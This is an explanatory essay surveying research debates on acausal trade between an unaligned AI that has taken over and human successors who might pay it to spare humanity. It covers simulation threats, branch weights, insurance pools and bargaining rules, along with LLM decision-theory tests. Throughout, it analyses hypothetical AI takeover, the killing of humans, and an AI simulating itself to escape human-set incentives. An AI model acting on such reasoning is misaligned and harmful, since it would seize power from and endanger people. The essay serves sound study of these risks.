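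The third premise is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga changes the experiment so that only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Al knew beforehand that heads had a 10% chance and that someone would wake up feeling just like this however the coin landed, so he learns nothing about the coin from waking.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue that this is circular, because the step is justified only if you already accept the principle. Suppose that, in the original experiment, Al trusts his memories enough to be 90% sure that he is Al. "Heads and Al" and "tails and the duplicate" then each have a probability of 9%, and learning that one of them is true should raise his confidence in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began by thinking he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*,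 objects that principles like this confuse uncertainty with risk, because having no idea which of two people you are isn't the same as knowing that the chances are equal.

For Dr Evil it hardly matters whether the chance is 50% or 20%, because torture is so bad. The exact principle matters more when someone tries to change an agent's behaviour by adding copies, which made Elga uncomfortable with his own conclusion. Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by installing 100 brains in vats on his battlestation, each with experiences matching his and due to be tortured if it surrendered. When the letter arrived, he would have only a 1 in 102 chance of being Dup and a 98% chance of being one of his own brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr Evil with millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain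 race". Nelson, who had proposed deterring AIs in a similar way, guessed in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that Elga wouldn't surrender, though he admitted nobody could test this.

### Threats and offers

The Force's letter is a threat. It makes Dr Evil worse off than he would have been if the Force had never tried to influence him, and the Force has no reason to torture anyone except to make him surrender. An offer leaves the recipient at least as well off as if nobody had tried to influence them.

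An updateless agent may treat the two very differently, because it follows the policy that looked best before the message arrived. Before then, Dr Evil was sure he was the original and didn't care about duplicates, so his best policy was never to surrender. If he is updateless, he sticks to this policy even after reading the message, when he may be Dup. A Force that could predict this would have had no reason to make Dup.

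Refusing can be the best policy even for someone who does care about his duplicates. Suppose Dr Evil would lose 10 units of value by surrendering and 1,000 if a duplicate were tortured. The Force always makes the threat if it predicts that he will surrender. If it predicts that he will refuse, it still makes and carries out the threat with probability *r*. He loses 10 units if his policy is to surrender and 1,000 × *r* on average if his policy is to refuse, so refusing is better if *r* is below 1%. Against an enemy who can't predict him, or who enjoys torture, he might do better to give in.

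An agent that refuses a good offer loses only what it would have gained. This is one reason Matolcsi offers planets. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he agrees with Soares that successors shouldn't threaten simulated AIs with eternal torture for keeping too much of the universe. He suspects that even creating simulated copies of an AI that finds its life miserable could count as a threat.

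Whether something is a threat also depends on what the AI values. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses nothing when someone in another world simulates it and offers it ten planets. Another AI might care about how well its copies do on average. If it has taken over a real universe, a million simulated copies with ten planets each would greatly reduce that average, so it would prefer that nobody had made them. Soares argued that such an AI would treat the offer as technically a threat and ignore it.

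### The maximiser runs its own simulations

Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, replied to Matolcsi with a version of Elga's brain race. An AI that takes over the universe could later run many simulations of its younger self. The younger self would then think it was probably in one of those simulations, where it could pursue its own goals without trouble from humans. The simulations could be short and crude, as long as they were good enough to fool a young AI.

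He worked out how many the AI would need. Suppose human successors control worlds with total weight *p* and run *s* simulations in each. The maximiser controls the remaining worlds, each containing the original AI and *n* simulations of it. If the young AI counts every copy of itself and multiplies by the weight of the worlds where the copy exists, its chance of being in a human-run simulation is

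*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(*n* + 1)).

To reduce the young AI's probability of being in a human-run simulation to some small number *q*, the maximiser needs *n* to be about *s* × *p* / *q*, as long as *p* is also small. If *p* is 0.001 and *s* is 1,000,000, the young AI starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a human-run simulation. To reduce this to 1%, the maximiser needs about 1,000,000 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 100,000 simulations in each of its worlds. This is a tenth of what the successors run in each of theirs, and it is enough because the maximiser's worlds have 999 times as much total weight.

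This way of counting goes beyond Elga's principle. Dr Evil and Dup live in the same world, whereas the original AI and the human-run simulations exist in different ones. The principle applies to them only if those worlds are parts of one larger reality, such as branches of a quantum multiverse. If only one of the worlds is real, an AI might agree with Nesov that a world doesn't become more likely by containing more copies of the AI. It would then put the chance of being in a human-run simulation at 0.1%, however many simulations the successors run.

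But the young AI may still have reason to spare humans even if it is unlikely to be in a human-run simulation, because the maximiser's own simulations also lower the chance that it is in base reality. With 100,000 of them, the chances are about 0.99% for a human-run simulation, 99% for one of the maximiser's and 0.001% for base reality. If the successors still offer ten planets and the Earth is worth one, the young AI gains 0.099 planets on average by sparing humans and loses 0.00001. The maximiser's simulations matter only if the young AI would gain something in them by not sparing humans.

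To keep one planet, the maximiser would have to outbid the successors by offering about a tenth of a planet in each of its 100,000 simulations, or 10,000 planets per world. Running more simulations would let it offer less in each, but the total would stay the same. Matolcsi made a similar point in reply to Bushnaq. He argued that the real burden is compensating the simulated AIs, and that an AI with linear values would never give up more than one planet to keep one, although some humans would give up much more than that to save the Earth.

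A paperclip maximiser can't really bribe its younger self. If the older AI gives a planet to a simulated copy, the copy turns it into paperclips, but the older AI would have done the same, so the copy gains nothing. The older AI could only influence the copy by threatening to waste planets, and so make fewer paperclips, if the copy spared humans.

Bushnaq's strategy is stronger for an AI that mainly wants to survive. The AI's older self could promise to keep running any copy that killed the humans. Matolcsi had considered a milder version, in which an AI conquers the universe, simulates its youth many times and lets all the copies survive. He didn't know how to reason about this and thought it might make an AI unwilling to hand over power. He still expected the AI to spare humans, because doing so takes few resources and helps it survive if humans are running the simulation.

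Timing is another problem. Dr Evil has to install his brains in vats before the letter arrives, but an AI can't run many simulations of itself until it has taken over, by which time its younger self has already decided what to do. If the AI follows causal decision theory, it has no reason to run them by then. An updateless AI might run them for the sake of its earlier decision, but such an AI also shouldn't care how many copies it has.

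### When only the total payment matters

Bushnaq doubted that the race would happen. He thought a paperclip maximiser with a good decision theory would choose whatever leads to the most paperclips overall, so it would care about how likely humans were to win and how much they would give it in return, but not about how many times they simulated it.

The exchange condition leads to the same conclusion. If *p* is 0.001 and the maximiser must give up one planet to spare humans, the successors have to give more than 999 planets in total in each of their worlds. They could give 1,000 planets to one simulated AI or one planet to each of 1,000. As long as the simulated AIs have the same goal, the choice makes no difference to an updateless maximiser.

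For other AIs it does matter how the successors divide the payment. Suppose they have ten million planets to give, and *p* is still 0.001:

| How the AI decides | A million simulations, ten planets each | One simulation, ten million planets |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless, values paperclips everywhere | Spares humans | Spares humans |
| Causal, counts every copy | Spares humans | Spares humans |
| Causal, gives a world no extra weight for having more copies | Takes the Earth | Spares humans |
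| Causal, counts every copy but ignores chances below 1% | Spares humans | Takes the Earth |

In the third row, the AI thinks it has a 0.1% chance of being simulated and considers only the payment to its own copy. A payment of ten planets is then worth 0.01 planets on average, less than the one it would give up, while a payment of ten million is worth 10,000. Matolcsi prefers the million simulations because he isn't convinced that the AI will maximise expected value, and a high chance of being in a simulation might persuade it when a tiny chance of a huge reward would not. Using the million simulations helps persuade the AI in the fourth row but wouldn't persuade the one in the third. More simulations also help if an AI wants something that has an upper limit, such as its own survival, because successors can't offer one copy more than certain survival.

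Bushnaq compared the situation to two people negotiating over a chocolate pie. If Alice would win a fight over it with probability 1 − *p*, Bob might be able to negotiate a share of roughly *p*. He can't get a bigger share by promising to simulate Alice many times in the worlds where he wins. Bushnaq didn't know whether humanity's share would keep it alive for an hour, a year or a billion years.

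Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that simulating the AI millions of times wouldn't work and was "mostly a distraction". He thought the core of the post was a trade across the multiverse that could get humanity a planet in the worlds where it loses. Soares also thought that neither the simulations nor their number made a difference. In his view, an AI that cares about the outside world doesn't care how many of its copies are in simulations.

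Matolcsi accepted this for ideal agents but thought his critics were far too confident that the first AI to take over would be ideal. He still had in mind an AI that reasons causally. A critic denied that many people reason this way, citing how they respond to threats. Matolcsi conceded that an AI that could be swayed by simulations might eventually lose out to other simulators, but he hoped humans would be the first simulators it thought of. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expected competition from other civilisations to increase what humans would have to offer in return for anything such an AI could give.

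Matolcsi also thought there was about a 50% chance that successors would need to run some kind of simulation anyway, to find out what unaligned AIs want and which of them spare humans. If so, running a million simulations would require few additional resources, since the planets account for most of the resources needed. This is a good reason to run some simulations, but it doesn't make a larger number more persuasive.

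Matolcsi and Soares also disagreed about what probability a young AI should assign to being simulated. Matolcsi imagined that evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches and runs two simulations of a takeover in each of them. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so the AI should put the chance that it is simulated at two thirds. Soares objected that civilisations that succeed at alignment don't know exactly which AIs arise in other branches. They can simulate plausible ones, but they would have to spread their simulations over an enormous number of possibilities, most of which never occur in base reality.

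Matolcsi answered that the young AI doesn't know which possibilities occur either. It can observe the strength of gravity and how many eyes its creators have, but it can't tell whether these details are more typical of real worlds or simulated ones. If it can't tell at all, a two-thirds probability of being simulated seems right. If it could tell that its observations were a million times more likely in a real world than in one of the successors' simulations, the odds would change from 2:1 in favour of being simulated to 500,000:1 against. But a young AI may not be able to work out these relative likelihoods. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that judges would agree with him, and Soares was willing to bet that they wouldn't.

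### How language models decide

Nobody can test how a superintelligence would decide, but researchers can put similar puzzles to language models. The best known is Newcomb's problem. You can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory favours taking one box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the $1 million, while causal decision theory favours taking both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses "Newcomblike" for any problem in which your action is evidence about more than its effects.

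In December 2024, Oesterheld and others released a set of questions about such problems and found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. In 2026, Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested its model Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continued, future AIs would be less likely to follow causal decision theory, which would weaken Matolcsi's main reason for running many simulations.

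The results don't show whether capable models are becoming updateless. In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, members of the team behind the questions explained that evidential and updateless theories almost always give the same answers on this set. Leaving aside some questions that also test other attitudes, they found 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. The two theories gave the same answer on 13 of these, so updatelessness couldn't explain the disagreement there. They gave different answers on only two. When someone asked Opus 4.7 directly whether it endorsed evidential decision theory, it said no.

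These attitudes are hard to measure, as the questions the team set aside show. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to follow causal rather than evidential decision theory, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but a model might give it for reasons unrelated to which theory it prefers. The team tentatively plans to add more questions that measure updatelessness separately.

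*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) also tested behaviour in games. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, and never at the highest levels. Each figure comes from only ten samples.

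The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. As similarity rose, they increasingly used Hofstadter's argument that players who think alike will make the same choice, and they rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. A paperclip maximiser could reason the same way.

Kundu and colleagues also model this reasoning mathematically. They assume that if you change your strategy, the other player makes the same change with probability *b*. In Oesterheld's game of giving the other player $3 or taking $1, suppose both players are taking. If you switch to giving, you get $3 × *b* on average instead of $1, so switching is better when *b* is above one third. At *b* = 0 the model gives the ordinary notion of equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 exact copies choose whichever shared strategy is best for them.

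In these experiments, the models were told how similar their partner was, but a maximiser would have to judge for itself how closely its decisions matched those of human successors. Current models don't seem very good at this. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high. An AI with this bias might give something up for partners who would not have done the same for it.

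## Whether human successors can afford the price

A maximiser that understands acausal trade will still trade only if it gains paperclips by doing so. In 2022, two years before Matolcsi's post, Soares argued against the idea that a maximiser would leave humanity a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation. He said the idea rested on a misreading of logical decision theory, his name for the family of theories that includes the updateless rule.

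An agent of this kind takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's decision depends on the agent's choice. If somebody puts money in both boxes without predicting that choice, the agent takes both. It also defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, unless it expects to meet many partners who would punish it for doing so. In Soares's view, a civilisation that builds a maximiser whose actions it cannot predict is in the same position as the rock and gets nothing.

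### Why the payment has to come from other worlds

Soares considered a case that favours the humans. They have a maximiser locked in a computer, and it can neither trick them nor break out. They offer to release it if it will later give them half of the universe. After studying its code, they think there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word. Releasing it would therefore give them a quarter of the universe on average, which may be more than they can expect from the next AI, so they let it out. But they would have released a dishonest maximiser on the same grounds. The maximiser would make half as many paperclips if it kept its word, and doing so would not have made its release any more likely, so it keeps the whole universe.

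A machine benefits from being honest only if the humans can tell an honest machine from a dishonest one. Soares thought that anyone who understood artificial minds that well could probably build an aligned AI instead.

Humans also can't compensate the maximiser with resources it gave them. If it gives them half of the universe and they return 1% of the universe, it ends up with 51% when it could have had 100%. The compensation has to come from worlds where humans already control resources. When a reader suggested this in 2022, Soares agreed that it might work but doubted that the survivors would want it. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good for humans as two small ones. If so, they would lose by giving up part of their own universe to gain a small part of another.

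In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi answered that only the people who want the trade need to give up resources for it. Greenblatt accepted the essay's argument that an AI would not give humans a large share of the universe, but he thought the argument failed for a tiny share, which would be enough to keep everyone alive.

### How much the surviving branches weigh

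In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum event splits the world into one weighted branch for each possible outcome. The human successors who carry out humanity's side of the trade would live in branches where humanity aligned its AI. Soares doubted that these branches have enough weight.

You can think there is a 20% chance that humanity will succeed at alignment without thinking that it succeeds in 20% of branches. You might put the chance that some distant digit of pi is even at 50% if you haven't looked it up, but it is the same digit in every branch. Soares thought that success at alignment was mostly like this. It depends on how hard the problem is and how competent our civilisation is, so if we fail, we probably fail in nearly every branch.

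Suppose a doomed world would have succeeded only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone the other way. The surviving branches then have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (Knight Lee, 2025) gives a round figure of 10²² reachable stars. If the survivors turned all of them into paperclips, the maximiser would value that at 10²² × 2.6 × 10⁻²³ = 0.26 stars, so it would not give up a whole star in return.

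But sparing humans might take much less than a star, or much more. The table shows how many such events could separate a world from success before a deal became impossible. The last column uses Matolcsi's guess that people would give up a ten-millionth of their resources. The figures measure resources by mass and treat every star as the size of the Sun.

| What the maximiser gives up | Share of its universe | Limit if successors pay everything | Limit if they pay a ten-millionth |
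|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 91 events | 68 events |
| One star | 10⁻²² | 73 events | 49 events |
| A year's delay, no aliens nearby | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 32 events | 8 events |
| A year's delay, aliens 100 million light years away | 10⁻⁸ | 26 events | 3 events |

Even at 75 events, the survivors could still compensate the maximiser for sparing the Earth if it gave up only the planet's matter. A year's delay is far harder to compensate for. Matolcsi acknowledged that this would be difficult if only one branch in a billion survived.

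The weight of the survivors also depends on how long ago their branches split from ours. People in a branch that split off last week have our memories and families, and would badly want to save us. But if we were already doomed last week, hardly any of those branches survive. If the split was fifty years ago, different children have been born since by chance, and a luckier population may well have succeeded. Those survivors are mostly different people, though, with less reason to care about us in particular and many more lost worlds to rescue. Matolcsi thought the number of lost worlds was irrelevant, because there are also many more surviving branches to share the work, and only the ratio between the two matters.

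Soares later explained that he chose 75 because it is roughly the point where the survivors can't buy a star, not as an estimate of anyone's odds. His best guess was that saving a doomed world from its position in 2024 would take more than 75 events, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. He thought 75 would very likely be enough if they started fifty years earlier.

### If the odds were that small

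Matolcsi thought the world was too chaotic for such odds, even over five years. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip development, or the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalise the experiments. Either could change whether people solve alignment in time.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt then applied the argument to Soares's own career. Quantum chance affects which child a couple conceives, and so whether Soares exists. If his existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by only one in 10 billion, then a single chance event 35 years ago changed humanity's odds by that much, which is trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt thought chance events over ten years could also change the odds by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Perhaps ten such events could have spared Soares a week of illness. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the extra week of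 work would lower the risk by about one in 10 trillion. Matolcsi argued that if chance events could change the odds by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, neither could Soares's work, and Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

Soares replied that he doesn't know which kind of world he is in. Some worlds may be doomed whatever he does, but the ones where his choices matter give him enough reason to work.

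Both sides can be right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is manageable, so that half of all branches survive, and a 90% chance that it is so hard that only 2⁻⁷⁵ of them do. The average weight of surviving branches is then 5%, and work on alignment is clearly worthwhile. A maximiser that didn't know which case it was in would accept a little over 19 times what it gave up in return. But if it had learned that alignment is very hard, and acted on that knowledge, it would use only the 2⁻⁷⁵. An updateless maximiser might still use the 5%, depending on how much of its knowledge it sets aside. The survivors would have to be updateless in the same way, since they would be giving up resources for the sake of worlds where the facts of computer science were different.

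### What sparing humans might cost

Greenblatt thought that about one hundred-millionth of the available resources should be enough to keep an AI from killing everyone. He conservatively assumed that evolved life controls 1% of the multiverse by weight and would give a millionth of its resources to save civilisations like ours (0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸). He actually guessed that evolved life controls about half.

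Matolcsi used the same figure as an upper limit on the loss from a year's delay. If today's eight billion people divided the universe equally, any 80 of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it. More than 80 would have to contribute, because human worlds may weigh less than AI worlds and the AI must gain from the trade.

This amount would only be enough to get the AI to spare humans once it had almost complete control. Greenblatt expected that changing how it took over would take far more, as would any delay while several AIs were competing. An AI also gives up the most by sparing humans during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant successors. If its early choices don't depend on what those successors would do, they have no reason to give it anything in return. Greenblatt thought a binding commitment from humanity might help, though aliens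 or people in other branches would have to make similar commitments.

### An insurance pool of civilisations

If humans fail in nearly all of their branches, perhaps more competent species can give the AIs resources to spare them. Greenblatt described this as insurance. In his simplest example, there are three inhabited planets with equal weight, and each has an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Each species would trade up to a thousandth of its future resources to survive. They agree that any planet that keeps control will give resources to the AIs on the others in exchange for sparing their makers. The agreement lowers each species' chance of dying from 50% to 12.5%, because they die only if all three planets lose control. The survivors help only species that would have done the same for them.

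Soares objected that nobody shares a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized throat tumour. A competent civilisation could think a little longer, realise that it was competent, and leave the pool. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking. He saw the situation as exactly like a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, where an updateless agent pays even if it could look the digit up.

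Soares didn't think the two cases were alike. An agent can reasonably agree to ignore a fact if what it gets in return is worth more than knowing the fact would be. It loses little by ignoring a digit of pi. But asking a civilisation to ignore how well it can think means offering it a deal that holds only if it doesn't examine the terms. He also thought a competent civilisation would have better uses for the resources it set aside as insurance, such as bargaining with an AI that its own rogue members might have launched.

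Greenblatt answered that the pool could consist of civilisations that look about as badly prepared as ours, and that each think they have, say, an 85% chance of losing. None would need to be clearly more competent than we are. Even if alignment turned out to be very hard, he expected more than 0.1% of these civilisations to survive, and thought that would be enough.

The arithmetic supports him if he is right about the 0.1%. If a fraction *f* of members survive and sparing each lost species takes a share *c* of a universe, each survivor has to give up slightly more than *c* × (1 − *f*) / *f* of a universe. With *c* at one hundred-millionth and *f* at 0.1%, that is about a hundred-thousandth of what each survivor owns. If only one member in a billion survives, each survivor would have to give ten times what it owns.

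Soares expected the failures to be highly correlated. If Earth fails because alignment is too hard for any civilisation like ours, nearly every civilisation in a pool of similar ones will fail too. In the example with three planets, if one hidden fact decides the outcome everywhere, either all three species survive or all three die, so the agreement saves nobody.

Greenblatt was more optimistic. He put the chance of an AI takeover on Earth at about 35%, and thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, about 30% of civilisations in our position would keep control. His "wild guess" was that insurance schemes had a 35% chance of mattering, or 20% on Soares's gloomier view of our prospects, provided that simple kindness had not already achieved most of what they could. Both men thought kindness was more likely than insurance to secure human survival.

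### Rival bids and cheaper rescues

Human successors might not be the only bidders. Soares imagined an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the maximiser turns its own last planet into staples. If both AIs value planets linearly, they can't both gain from this unless each is better at making what the other wants. Matolcsi thought few AIs would want the Earth in particular as much as humans do. A maximiser could also accept two bids if they were for different planets.

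The survivors could also save people without giving the maximiser anything. Soares suggested that members of the pool might work out who had died and recreate them in simulations on their own computers. If they would otherwise give the maximiser ten planets to save one, they could use all ten for the people they recreated. Habryka wasn't sure he would prefer saving humanity in another universe to rebuilding the Earth in his own.

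Whether a distant copy of a dead person is a substitute for their survival depends on whether you think the copy is that person. A copy made elsewhere doesn't stop an AI from killing the friends and children whom Matolcsi wants to protect. Greenblatt thought most people probably care about what happens in base reality. Soares argued that if distant simulations don't feel real or relevant to you, payments in distant branches may not feel real or relevant to the maximiser either.

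He thought humans were more likely to survive as brain scans sold to aliens. In this scenario, the maximiser kills everyone but scans their brains, because storing the scans takes very few resources and it may one day meet aliens who want them. The aliens then buy the scans with resources in the same universe. Neither side has to predict a partner it will never meet, and the maximiser doesn't have to delay its expansion. Greenblatt estimated that running the scanned minds in a reasonable way would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, but he noted that people don't want to die and be scanned. What happened to the scanned people would also depend on the aliens' motives. Some aliens might want to give them a good life, and others might want them for reasons that humans would find strange or horrible.

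### What Soares conceded

Matolcsi and Soares disagreed about how human successors could compensate the right AIs without knowing which ones exist. They were negotiating the terms of a bet on this when Soares conceded the disputed point, so they never made the bet.

One commenter supposed that describing a misaligned AI's goals takes 100 bits. There would then be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible AIs, too many for successors to give ten planets to each. Matolcsi replied that each surviving branch can use a quantum event to choose one AI at random and give planets only to that one. An AI that arises in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the lost branches then receives planets in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the surviving ones, and the exchange is as good as if there were only one kind of AI.

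That works if the survivors choose among AIs that really arise somewhere. Soares argued that they couldn't. He compared the problem to a gas that started out compressed in one corner of a box and has since spread. You can easily invent an arrangement of the particles that looks right today, but almost none of these arrangements would lead back to the corner if you ran time backwards. Similarly, the AIs that the survivors invent would almost never match real ones, and every extra bit of uncertainty halves what a real AI receives. Soares thought that an estimate of 50 extra bits was generous to the survivors, and that 1,000 was quite possible. With 50 extra bits, and humans surviving in one branch in a billion, the survivors couldn't buy a single star.

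Soares later called this argument "straightforwardly incorrect". The survivors could watch for real alien species about to launch an AI, and use those as their sample. They could even use invented AIs, as long as an AI couldn't tell whether it was one of them and the real ones didn't have predictably different goals. Each AI could then expect to end up with more by accepting the trade. Soares also conceded that his earlier arguments had wrongly implied that only a vanishingly small share of aliens would act from something like a contractual obligation rather than on a whim.

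He still had doubts about how much the surviving branches weigh and how closely failures are correlated, and he still thought the whole scheme amounts to a sale to nearby aliens. Aliens gain nothing by hiding from an AI, waiting for it to give its makers one star, and then rewarding it with two. They could openly buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers the other. Either way, the AI gains one star and its makers have one. He also noted that people who say they would rescue doomed aliens rarely add "but only if they would have done the same for us". This suggested to him that they were moved by kindness rather than trade, and that we would depend on whatever aliens have in place of kindness. He still expected the result to be "weird rather than nice".

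Matolcsi still wanted successors to run some simulations of their own, because an AI might eventually find no friendly aliens within reach and then have no reason to keep anyone to sell to them. Another reader argued that an ideal reasoner could tell a simulation from reality, because simulators would create so many worlds that don't match any real one. Soares agreed that a superintelligence might be very hard to fool, and that simulators could get much less in trade if so, but he thought this hardly mattered while nearby aliens could still make an open offer.

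### Trading with worlds where logic is different

Knight Lee tried to avoid the problem of scarce survivors in another way. If alignment is very hard, humans lose in nearly every branch, but the maximiser could be wrong about that even if it has a proof. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes a scheme in which powerful simulators edit the minds of the beings they create, so that these beings never think about certain parts of mathematics and believe false mathematics instead. Simulated wizards, for example, might be certain that mathematics requires magic to exist.

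The simulators change the beings' beliefs about who ends up ruling a universe. They watch how a being that thinks it has absolute power treats weaker ones. If it spares some resources for them, it receives much more in the simulators' own world. If it doesn't, it receives less but isn't punished. A maximiser that has proved humans always lose can't be quite sure nobody has tampered with the proof.

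Under the scheme, the successors must still give resources to the agents that pass in order for humans to be spared. But Lee claimed that trade with an updateless maximiser is no longer zero-sum. In an ordinary trade between branches, Lee argued, every deal leaves more paperclips and fewer happy humans in total. Under this scheme, the maximiser gains if alignment turns out to be easy and humans gain if it turns out to be hard, so each is insured against the case where it would otherwise lose almost everywhere.

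Lee needs the maximiser to use only a billionth of its universe for humans. If it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to being in such a test, it should agree for any reward above a thousandth of a universe. But nobody knows how a superintelligence would assign a probability to its own logic being false, and Lee could only hope that the probability would be high enough.

One reader thought a superintelligence would learn very little about what is common elsewhere from a few humans running strange tests to fool it, and that a civilisation without an alignment problem would have no reason to run them. The reader also doubted that anyone could edit a superintelligence's thinking so thoroughly. Lee answered that the subjects could be much less intelligent, and that the simulators could rewind any subject that noticed something wrong. Other civilisations might also fear losing a conflict of their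 own, which would give them the same reason to run tests.

Matolcsi found the idea interesting but asked how an AI that doubts logic itself could know what its simulators want. They might be crystal people who care about rocks. Lee suggested being kind to every weaker agent, since there are enough stars for all of them. Matolcsi replied that there are not enough if "agent" can mean anything and the agents needn't already exist. Lee expected beings that love torture to be rare because evolution would seldom produce them, but beings from a world with different mathematics needn't have evolved at all. Matolcsi agreed that such trades might eventually be worth trying, but he thought there was a decent chance they wouldn't work and preferred to start with nearby branches.

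## How one equilibrium could be chosen over another

A reader of Miller and Turchin's letter doubted that a superintelligence would need the letter, since it could work out the contents itself. Miller replied that there are "multiple acausal trade equilibria" and that talking about them could favourably change which one we are in.

He is right that the trade model has several equilibria. A 1% concession can be exchanged for any share of the successors' resources between 9% and 99% in a stable deal, and having no deal is also stable. The rest of his claim is true only if something determines which outcome occurs, what people say today is connected to whatever determines it, and the connection works in their favour.

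It also matters whom the equilibrium favours. If Miller lives in a simulation, he gets the same treatment whether the successors give up 9% or 99%, so he should mainly want some deal to be made. The successors have to give up that share, so they care a great deal about its size.

### Rules for dividing the gain

Suppose again that human successors control worlds with weight *p* = 0.1 and that the maximiser gives humans *y* = 1% of its resources. If the successors give it a share *x* of theirs in return, the maximiser gains 0.1*x* − 0.009 compared with no deal, and humans gain 0.1√(1 − *x*) − 0.01. Successors who could dictate *x* would choose 9%, or slightly more so that the maximiser gains something, while a maximiser that could dictate it would choose just under 99%.

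Economists have proposed rules for dividing such gains more evenly. One is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. Here that is a price of about 66%, where the product is about 0.00275, compared with 0.00272 at 60% and 0.00273 at 70%. The exact maximum is where 3*s*² − 0.2*s* − 0.91 = 0, with *s* = √(1 − *x*), which gives *s* ≈ 0.585.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable deal. The maximiser could gain at most 0.09, at a price of 99%, and humans could gain at most about 0.085, at a price of 9%. The solution is therefore a price of about 63%, at which each side gets 60% of its maximum.

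| How the price is set | Share the successors pay | Maximiser's value | Humans' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors dictate | 9% | 0.900 | 0.185 |
| Halfway between the limits | 54% | 0.945 | 0.158 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 63% | 0.954 | 0.151 |
| Nash solution | 66% | 0.957 | 0.149 |
| Nash solution after a threat | 81% | 0.972 | 0.133 |
| Maximiser dictates | 99% | 0.990 | 0.100 |

In the fifth row, both sides accept that the harm threatened in the trade model will happen if they don't make a deal, which lowers the humans' disagreement point from 0.1 to 0.05. Any given deal then counts as a bigger gain for humans, and the maximiser gets a better deal without harming anyone. The Nash price rises from 66% to 81%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky price rises to about 72%.

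A threat can leave its target worse off than if nobody had bargained. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which two players would get 3 each without a deal. The first player can threaten an action that would give the first player 2 and the second −3. The Nash bargaining solution based on this threat gives the first player 4.75 and the second 2.5. Treutlein thinks rational agents should probably refuse to bargain from a baseline set by a threat, for much the same reasons that an updateless agent may ignore threats.

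### Why the two sides may use different rules

Treutlein models agents in different universes who cooperate because they reason alike, without simulating each other. These agents also have too many equilibria to settle on a deal without some further way of choosing. In the dependency equilibria he uses, the agents share beliefs about how their actions are linked, and each agent's action is the best one given what it implies about the others' actions. He proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than the ordinary equilibrium without cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium, and he suggests using bargaining theory to choose among them.

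He thinks the Nash solution is the likeliest choice. It is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions:

- No side can do better without another doing worse.
- The units in which each side measures its own value make no difference.
- Swapping the players' names makes no difference.
- Removing deals that nobody would have chosen makes no difference.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates the last of these. Suppose something prevents the successors from ever paying more than 70%. The Nash price is still 66%, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky price falls from 63% to about 52%, because the most the maximiser could get has fallen. Defenders of that solution see this as fair, since they think a party with better possibilities should get more.

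The Nash solution also emerges from a model in which two people take turns making offers, with a small chance each time that the talks break down. The outcome approaches the Nash solution as that chance approaches zero. Treutlein searched the academic literature and found more than ten times as many papers on bargaining models for the Nash solution as for its rival. He admits that this may be partly because Nash is more famous and published first. He argues that distant agents would look for plausible conditions and find the same ones, but he calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a proof.

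Even the small difference between 63% and 66% could prevent a deal, if the successors refuse to give more than 63% and the maximiser refuses to accept less than 66%. Each would be insisting on the rule that suits it better. They could allow for small differences, but a party known to be flexible gives the other a reason to demand more.

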